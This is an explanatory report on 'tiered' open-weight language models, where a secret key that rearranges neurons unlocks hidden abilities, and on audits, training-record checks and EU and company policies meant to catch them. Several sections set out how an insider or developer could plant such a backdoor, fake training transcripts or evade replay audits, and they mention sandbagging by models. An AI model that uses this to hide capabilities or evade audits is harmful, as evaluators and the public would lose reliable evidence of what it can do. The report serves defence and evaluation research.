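This restored the order completely in all nine image and video networks tested. With strong random noise added to the weights, it still put at least 99 per cent of the neurons back in place in eight of the networks, but only 58 per cent in the ninth, an object detector. In one network, the same noise raised the error rate from 26 to 71 per cent without causing a single mismatch. Someone adding noise to prevent matching could therefore ruin the public model before succeeding.

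The method needs the original network as a reference, so shuffling is worth doing only against someone who doesn't have it. A developer who planted the key has the original and can issue a corrected key within minutes. Shuffling could help a company that feared one of its engineers had planted a tier, but only if the engineer had not kept a copy of the weights.

A key could also survive simple shuffling without any reference if it identified neurons by rank instead of position. The user would sort each layer's neurons by norm and then swap, say, the 40th in one layer with the 310th in another. Shuffling doesn't change the norms, so the ranking would stay the same. This version would be more fragile, because De Sousa Trias and colleagues found that neurons' norms can differ by as little as 0.00001, so that slightly rounding the weights changes their ranking.

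Fine-tuning the public configuration might do more damage to a hidden model, because it changes the weights with no loss term to protect the keyed configuration. El Feghali and colleagues fine-tuned the public configuration in their extraction test, but don't report applying the key afterwards to see how many biographies survived. The experiment would be easy, and without it we don't know how much fine-tuning would be needed to erase them.

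### Backdoor removal with a proof

Mathematical proofs show that some backdoors activated by a trigger in the input can be removed without first being detected. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing one's hands, which removes any germs without anyone having to see them.

They start from an old method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo n, starting again from 0 whenever it reaches n, and gives wrong answers for a random 15 per cent of inputs. To find x + y, the user chooses a random number u, runs the program to compute x + u and y − u, and runs it again to add the two results, which cancels u. All three steps are correct about 61 per cent of the time (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85), so repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very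 unlikely, even if the user doesn't know which inputs the program gets wrong.

The same idea works for a model that predicts a quantity, if the true relationship is close to linear. Suppose an attacker has corrupted the prediction for one particular input. The defender draws a line through that input, queries the model at two random points elsewhere on the line, and extends the trend to the original input. If the predictions at distances 3 and 5 from the input are 10 and 14, the trend gives 4 at the input. Repeating this with other lines and taking the median protects against the occasional bad point. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that the number of queries needed doesn't depend on how many variables the input has. In the basic version, though, errors can grow in proportion to the number of variables.

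They prove similar results for polynomials and for a class of yes-or-no functions that includes short decision trees. For that class, the defender can build a complete new model over which the attacker has almost no influence. The defender queries the suspect model to find out which features matter, then estimates the importance of each from fresh data.

All the proofs assume that the ground truth has a simple mathematical form and that the defender knows how the inputs are distributed. Neither assumption holds for general language. The linear and polynomial methods also correct answers one at a time. This wouldn't stop someone who has the weights and a key, because that person doesn't rely on the public configuration's answers.

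Building a new model is more promising. In principle, a developer could train a network from random weights to imitate the public configuration, and publish only that network. The old key would be useless because the positions it lists would have no special meaning in the new network. The public configuration never recalled any of the biographies in testing, so a network trained on its answers would be unlikely to learn them. But this would require something close to a second pretraining run, and the copy would probably be somewhat worse than the original. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues count a defence as useful only if it takes far fewer resources than training a new model.

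### Replaying part of the training

A Tiered Language Model leaves much clearer evidence in its training than in its weights. The developer has to run the keyed configuration throughout pretraining, then train that configuration on private data. If an auditor could verify that neither happened, they would not need to search for a key.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose that developers give auditors a transcript containing the training data, code, settings and a series of checkpoints. The auditor chooses a segment between two checkpoints, loads the first, repeats the training, and compares the result with the second. Write W₀ for the recorded starting weights, W₁ for the recorded end weights and V for the weights the auditor gets. The error is

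‖V − W₁‖ / ( ½ ‖V − W₀‖ + ½ ‖W₁ − W₀‖ ),

which is the distance between the two results divided by the average distance travelled. It is rarely exactly zero, because processors round intermediate results in slightly different ways. If the weights moved a distance of 10 and the two results are 0.1 apart, the error is 0.01.

A hidden tier should produce a far larger error. Suppose the transcript describes ordinary training, but the developer was secretly training 5 per cent of the weights through the keyed configuration. If all weights move by similar amounts, and the secret and declared updates to that 5 per cent are unrelated, the error from those weights alone is about √(2 × 0.05), or 0.32. The other 95 per cent would also have slightly different values, because the developer trained them for both configurations.

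Replaying any one segment of pretraining should expose a tier of the kind El Feghali and colleagues built. Even if the developer ran the keyed configuration only once every 20 steps, a segment of 1,000 steps would contain 50 such runs. Nobody has tried such a replay on a tiered model, but the expected difference is so large that failure would be surprising.

The private training is easier to hide. Teaching the smaller model the biographies took about 7 million tokens, or 0.04 per cent of the pretraining amount, and a developer could fit that into one segment. Choi and colleagues simulated a similar case with a small language model, GPT-2, by secretly adding data to one of 18 segments. They found the right segment by its unusually large change in the weights, then confirmed the addition by replaying that segment. However, they warn that their method would miss a modest amount of data added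 to only a few segments.

They also developed checks that need less computation, based on their finding that a model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just trained on. If a checkpoint shows no such improvement on the text it was supposedly trained on just before it was saved, the transcript is probably false. These checks use 1.3 per cent as much computation as the original training. But they can't detect a keyed pass, because the developer did train on the declared text and also did something else. Detecting a keyed pass requires replaying the training, and replaying one of the 18 segments takes more than 5 per cent of the computation used in the original run.

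*PoTS* (2025) describes another method that takes little computation, checking individual training steps for signs of poisoned data. In most of the language models studied, it detected poisoning when at least about 10 per cent of the samples in a step were poisoned. It isn't clear that it would detect a keyed pass on ordinary English text.

### False transcripts

A dishonest developer could try to fake a harmless training record for a dangerous model. The simplest way is to present the finished weights as the random weights that training started from. A more sophisticated way is to construct or reorder training examples so that ordinary training steps move the weights in a chosen direction.

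Choi and colleagues block both methods with a hash, a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing one character of the file gives an unrelated code. They combine the hashes of all the training data into a seed, which determines both the initial weights and the order of the data. The developer can't design examples to suit particular weights, because any change to the examples also changes the initial weights and the order. This defence doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own training data during training. This limitation may matter less for hidden tiers, because the key has to be in use from the start of pretraining.

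If the developer knows in advance which segments the auditor will replay, it can be honest in those and cheat in the rest. *SciCheck* (2026) requires the trainer to record a hash covering all the checkpoints from one pass through the data before a random draw decides which to keep for replay. The trainer can then delete the others to save storage. Developers often pretrain language models for only about one pass through the data, so they would have to divide the run into shorter stages to get the same saving.

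### Audits without seeing the weights

Choi and colleagues' auditor receives the weights, the data and the code, and needs hardware that can repeat parts of the training. Few companies would agree to give an auditor that much access. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a private model on their data. It checks the training without showing the customer the weights.

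AFTUNE divides training into blocks, each covering a few layers for a few steps. During training, the company saves the signals and weights at the edges of every block and sends the customer hashes of both. Afterwards, the customer chooses some blocks, and a secure enclave (a sealed-off part of a processor that even the computer's owner can't tamper with) recalculates them. The customer learns only whether the results match.

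This slowed the training of Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, by 11 to 28 per cent, depending on block size. Checking one block took half a minute to two minutes. Storage is a bigger obstacle. The setting that needed the least space used 179 gigabytes for 2,048 training samples, so ten million samples would take nearly 900 terabytes at the same rate.

The chance of catching a cheat depends on how many blocks the cheating affects. If a fraction π of the blocks is checked at random and k of them are false, the probability of finding at least one is roughly

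1 − (1 − π)ᵏ.

If a fifth of the blocks are checked (π = 0.2), the chance of detection is 20 per cent for one false block and 83 per cent for eight. Jin and colleagues calculate that checking this share would have an 87 per cent chance of catching a company that replaced every layer of Llama-3.1-8B at a single step, or 98 per cent with smaller blocks. A random key moves neurons in most or all layers, so secretly inserting privately trained weights at one step should be about as easy to catch.

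AFTUNE starts from a base model whose hash the company has published, and doesn't check how that model was made. If the base model already has a hidden tier, even a perfect record of the fine-tuning won't reveal it. Casper and colleagues note that different people often modify and redistribute open-weight models many times. A record that starts after some of these changes leaves out pretraining, the stage a keyed tier depends on most.

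### A record of every update

Liu and Sharma's *Training Witnesses* (2026) also covers pretraining. Their system keeps a signed record of every weight update and replays a random selection of updates during training. Each entry includes the hash of a small "sketch" of the weights, which is their projection onto a fixed set of directions. Liu and Sharma prove that any change to the weights that leaves the sketch unaltered must affect many weights at once, which makes the change easier for a replay to catch.

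They tested the system on language models with between 100 million and 2 billion parameters. Training the largest took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. At that rate, keeping the record would add at most 16 hours to the three and a half days that El Feghali and colleagues spent pretraining their larger model. That is a modest increase for a small model, but nobody has published a test at the scale of gpt-oss-120b.

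An auditor can also check whether a particular document was in the training data. This helps determine whether a developer trained on the questions of a public test, but it is less useful for finding private data, because the auditor must already have the document.

The guarantee depends on a program that runs on the developer's own computers and signs the entries. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and assume that the developer can't forge its output or alter it undetected. They call this an engineering compromise. A version with stronger cryptographic protection is possible but slower.

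Some systems don't use the training history. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) uses a zero-knowledge proof, which lets an auditor verify a statement without seeing the data behind it. The developer commits to a set of weights, the auditor then chooses test sequences, and the proof shows that the scores came from those weights. The computation required doesn't depend on how long training took. The proof would stop a developer from submitting one model for testing and releasing another, but the scores would only measure the public configuration, whether or not the weights also contained a hidden tier.

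### Code that nobody reads

A verified training record helps against hidden tiers only if its last entry matches the hash of the released weights. Otherwise, the developer could finish the recorded run and then continue training in private. Such a record can't be created afterwards for models whose developers didn't keep one, but some open projects have something close to one. Choi and colleagues could run their tests on the Pythia models because the research group EleutherAI had published the models' checkpoints and the exact order of their training data.

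Even a complete record proves only that the developer followed the declared procedure, which might include the keyed pass. The code to swap some neurons, run the model and swap them back is only a few lines long, and a developer could describe it as a technique for making the network more robust. Replaying the training with that code would reproduce the weights exactly, so every check would succeed.

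Somebody therefore has to read the code, which conflicts with the secrecy that makes these systems attractive to companies. Liu and Sharma claim as one advantage of their system that it doesn't reveal the training method. The verifier receives a hash of the update procedure and can confirm that the developer used the same procedure throughout, but can't tell from the hash whether that procedure trains one model or two.

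## What to test before release

The public configuration can score the same whether or not the weights also hold a second configuration that requires a key, so a release decision needs evidence beyond those scores. The available evidence depends on who knows about the hidden ability. The developer may have planned it and kept the key, or an employee or supplier may have planted it without telling the developer. There may also be no key, only an undiscovered edit that would bring out an ability.

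### When the developer has the key

A developer who has the key can apply it and repeat every dangerous-capability test on the resulting configuration. Evaluators already do something similar when they test a model without its safeguards. Anthropic, for example, ran biology tests on a version of Mythos 5.1 that had not been trained to refuse. Tests with the safeguards in place measure how well they block dangerous requests, but not what the model could do for someone who got past them.

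A key produces a different model, so results from one configuration don't apply to the other. The evaluator has to repeat the tampering tests too, because an authorised user could fine-tune the keyed configuration. El Feghali and colleagues fine-tuned only the public configuration in their extraction test.

A model with several keys has more configurations than its developer intended. El Feghali and colleagues trained their three-key model in four configurations: with no key, with the first, with the first two, and with all three. But each key moves a separate set of weights, so someone with all three can apply any of 2³ = 8 combinations. The four untrained combinations probably work less well, which the evaluator can check by testing them. Ten keys would give 1,024 combinations. Automated tests could cover that many, but panels of biologists could not, so the evaluator would have to reserve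 the panels for the configurations that scored highest in the automated tests.

If the evaluator works for the developer, these tests can support a release decision about as well as tests of an ordinary model do. An outside evaluator must also trust that the developer has handed over every key, because testing one key doesn't show whether there are others. Only a record of the whole training run, including the code, could show that.

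### When an insider or supplier has it

A developer that doesn't know about a key can test only the public configuration and edited versions of it. Those tests found nothing for the 400 biographies, so the release decision has to be based on evidence about how the company made the weights.

An engineer planting a hidden tier would have several things to conceal. Running the keyed configuration takes extra computation and slightly slows the public model's progress. Colleagues watching an expensive training run closely might notice either effect, but they might also attribute it to ordinary inefficiency. The engineer would then have to train the tier parameters on private data and get the altered weights into the published file.

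Ordinary controls could block each of these steps. A second person can review the training code, a separate team can replay randomly chosen segments, and someone can check that the published file matches the last recorded checkpoint. Anthropic's history of its safety policy (2026) lists a 2024 plan to require code review and to require more than one person to authorise access to the weights. The plan was meant to prevent theft, but the same controls would make it harder to plant a key.

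An engineer who can teach a model a dangerous skill must already have the training data or another model with the skill. The most likely motive for hiding the skill in a released model is to smuggle it out, as Guo and colleagues imagined of their industrial spy. An engineer who can't carry a restricted model out of the building could hide some of its abilities in a file that the company publishes.

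Suppliers are harder to check than employees. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models often pass between many parties, which makes it easier for one person to insert a backdoor and harder to tell who is responsible for any harm. A company that downloads a base model, fine-tunes it and publishes the result has no record of the pretraining unless the supplier provides one. Without that record, the company can report that it found no hidden ability, but it can't claim that its tests rule one out.

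This matters less if the base model was public, because a supplier with the key could already use the hidden ability, and the company's new version adds little to the danger. If the supplier delivered the weights privately, publishing them could let anyone who has the key from the supplier use the hidden ability.

### When nobody planned a hidden ability

Most models presumably have no key. For these models, the concern is that some unknown edit, perhaps a new kind of fine-tuning, would bring out an ability the tests missed.

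Tampering tests are most informative for models whose weights nobody has arranged to defeat the tests. Random swaps damaged Qwen-3-8B instead of turning it into another useful model, and in Che and colleagues' experiments the different attacks tended to succeed or fail together. A developer can therefore base a release decision on the most successful of several attacks, run with a margin of money and skill over the expected attackers. OpenAI's fine-tuning of gpt-oss is the nearest published example. This approach is more reliable if the developer also kept dangerous material out of pretraining, since a short edit can't reveal knowledge that the model never acquired.

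The margin also has to allow for later advances. People will still have the weights in five years, and by then they may have better training methods, cheaper computers and stronger models to generate training data. Repeating the tests as methods improve can't undo the release, but it would show whether the original margin was large enough and help with decisions about the next model.

### Twenty holders of one key

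Companies already give some users more access than others. El Feghali and colleagues cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's trusted access programme for cyber defence as examples of restricting some abilities to authorised users. In 2024, Anthropic described plans to loosen safeguards for selected partners after judging how trustworthy they were and how beneficial their intended use would be.

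A developer that releases a tiered open-weight model can't correct a vetting mistake by closing the user's account, as it could if it ran the model on its own computers. The public already has the weights, and every authorised user of a tier has the same key, because the key describes where the weights in that particular file belong. The developer therefore can't cancel one user's key and leave the others working. If the key leaks, anyone with a copy of the file can use the hidden ability permanently, and the developer may not find out who leaked it.

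Suppose, to take invented figures, that 20 organisations hold the key and that each has a 2 per cent chance of leaking it in any year. If leaks are independent, the chance of at least one within three years is

1 − (1 − 0.02)^(20 × 3) = 1 − 0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 0.70.

With one holder, the chance of a leak would be about 6 per cent. To keep it at 5 per cent with 20 holders, each would need a yearly risk of less than 0.09 per cent. With 20 holders at the original rate, the chance of a leak over ten years is 98 per cent.

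Nobody knows the real rate, and leaks may not be independent. Holders who use the same insecure software, for instance, are more likely to leak together, which lowers the chance of at least one leak if each holder's own risk stays the same. But the calculation shows that the number of holders matters as much as how careful each of them is, and that the risk grows for as long as they keep their copies.

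The key's small size makes this worse because it makes the key easier to steal. The weights of a model with 100 billion parameters take up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes each. At one megabyte per second, copying them would take more than two days, long enough for somebody to notice. Copying the key, which El Feghali and colleagues estimate at 266 KiB, would take about a quarter of a second. They count the small size as an advantage, since a developer can send users a key far more easily than a set of extra weights.

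Dividing the key among several employees would help. In El Feghali and colleagues' tests, applying a random 90 per cent of the swaps brought out almost none of the biographies, so one person's part of the key would probably be useless. But a computer has to combine the parts before anyone can use the model, and a thief who copies the rearranged weights doesn't need the key. The thief could also work out the key by comparing the stolen weights with the public file to see which had moved. Running the rearranged model only inside secure enclaves would make its weights harder to steal, but would also limit what authorised users could do with it.

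### Tiered release or the strongest tier

El Feghali and colleagues argue for tiered release by comparing it with current practice. If a developer suppresses dangerous abilities before publishing a model, every user loses them because a few would misuse them, and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions) may still bring them out. If the developer offers the model only as an online service, nobody else can study the weights, and organisations with private data can't run the model on their own machines. A hospital, for example, might be able to use a tiered model where it could not use an online service.

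El Feghali and colleagues also prefer a key to a separate set of secret weights. They argue that withholding weights conflicts with the spirit of open science and prevents outsiders from studying them. One file is also easier to run for many users than several versions of a model. They describe their work as a first step and say that real use would require careful key management and tests with larger models, more realistic abilities and stronger attacks.

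The opposing view is that a developer should publish a tiered model only if it would be willing to publish the keyed configuration openly. The public file contains everything except a few hundred kilobytes, and the developer can't take it back. If the key is likely to leak eventually, locking the model only delays its open release. On this view, scores from the public configuration should not affect the decision, however low they are.

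Delay can be valuable, however. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models are 6 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones. If a key stays secret for three years, many other models may have the hidden ability by the time the key leaks, and defenders may have had time to prepare. This is a good argument for hiding an ability to find software flaws, which people can repair in the meantime, but a weak one for hiding the ability to design a new pathogen, because three years may not be enough time to prepare and a single misuse could be catastrophic.

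The likely damage from a leak should therefore decide which standard applies. A publisher that hides licensed text behind a key might accept a 70 per cent chance that the key leaks. But if a key unlocks a configuration that could replace world-leading weapons specialists, the developer should judge the release by that configuration. It could still offer that capability to vetted users by hosting a model whose weights it doesn't publish. Sending those users an adapter to run themselves would not solve the problem, because an adapter can leak just as a key can.

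### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to meet them. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules took effect in August 2025, and enforcement was set to begin a year later.

The Code's safety and security chapter, available in Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, requires companies to use state-of-the-art elicitation methods that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model, such as sandbagging. The methods it lists include fine-tuning. At a minimum, evaluators must match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model.

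The chapter doesn't mention keys that rearrange weights, but its definition of a model is broad enough to cover some of them. Under the chapter, one model may have many versions, including ones fine-tuned for different purposes. A risk assessment has to include the most advanced versions and the corresponding ones with few or no safeguards. A keyed configuration that the developer knows about would very probably count as one of these, so the developer would have to test it.

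Independent evaluators also need access to the most capable version on the market and to the one with the fewest safeguards. The developer can provide this through a service, so the evaluators don't need to hold the key themselves. They would then depend on the developer to apply the right key and to let them fine-tune the resulting model.

A key that the developer doesn't know about is much harder to fit into these rules. The definition of deception refers to the model's own behaviour, such as detecting a test and underperforming. The public configuration of a tiered model doesn't behave this way, because it really can't do the task. The Code lists checking the training data for tampering as one measure against sabotage by insiders. This check could miss a hidden tier, because in El Feghali and colleagues' method both configurations learn from the same harmless text during pretraining, and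 an insider could leave the later private data out of the records.

An exemption could widen this gap. A company doesn't need independent evaluators for a new model if it can treat the model as "similarly safe" to one it has already assessed. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher on a set of quick benchmarks and have no known differences that would materially increase the risk. A developer that knows about a dangerous key therefore can't honestly use the exemption, but one whose engineer planted a key without its knowledge could use it in good faith.

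The Code's security rules don't fit tiered models well either. Companies must protect a model's weights only until they publish or securely delete them. Read literally, the security duties end when a tiered model is published, which is when the secrecy of its key begins to matter most. Other parts of the Code might still protect the key. Safety measures must continue throughout a model's life and withstand attack, and keeping the key secret could count as a safety measure. The definition of a theft of weights also includes "associated assets", which might cover a key. If it does, a company would have to report a stolen key within five days.

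### Company frameworks

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) treats a single round of elicitation as "a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may do in real use, so a low score does not rule out greater capability. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes similar wording from the earlier *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) says is still the foundation of its approach.

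The *Frontier Governance Framework* also states that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold. A lower bound can't do this by itself, so OpenAI adds safety margins and a judgement based on all the evidence. If OpenAI can't rule it out, it may treat the model as having reached the threshold. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company did this with Astra after a few days of test results and expert advice.

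This precaution is sensible when the tests give some reason for concern. Applying it to hidden keys without such a reason would go too far. Nobody can rule out a key in a published model that has no pretraining record, so every such model would count as having crossed every threshold. A developer needs a specific reason to suspect a key, such as unexplained computation during training or an unusual pattern in the weights.

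In the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI defines sandbagging as a model's ability and tendency to respond very differently in evaluations than under real conditions. It proposes either finding an elicitation method that overcomes sandbagging or using a conservative upper bound on what the model would have scored. The second option requires an estimate of how far the model underperformed, which is what the evaluator was trying to find out. A public configuration performs the same in evaluations and under real conditions, so a hidden tier falls outside this definition too.

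Anthropic's original policy set specific figures, such as using 1 per cent of compute for elicitation and leaving a sixfold buffer below a threshold. In October 2024 the company replaced these with general requirements to match the efforts expected of adversaries and to estimate informally how further research would improve results. It said the science of evaluation was not mature enough to support a precise buffer. It also admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or having the model reason in steps.

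The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July sets no standard for elicitation and doesn't mention sandbagging or keyed weights. Anthropic commits instead to publishing regular reports with its evidence about each model's abilities and its reasoning about the risks. The passage closest to hidden tiers is an industry-wide recommendation that, at the higher thresholds, developers should be able to argue that even well-funded attackers are unlikely to cause a catastrophe using "stolen or modified model weights". For models that can automate AI research, the recommendation also covers malicious employees and unauthorised changes to models, which would include planting a key.

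METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists seven companies whose policies cover elicitation, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

A rule could cover keys by requiring a developer to declare every transformation of the published weights that it trained the model for, and to test each resulting version separately. An honest developer would already have this list, so complying would take little effort. Concealing a key would clearly break the rule, although a key that an insider added without the developer's knowledge would still be missing from the list.
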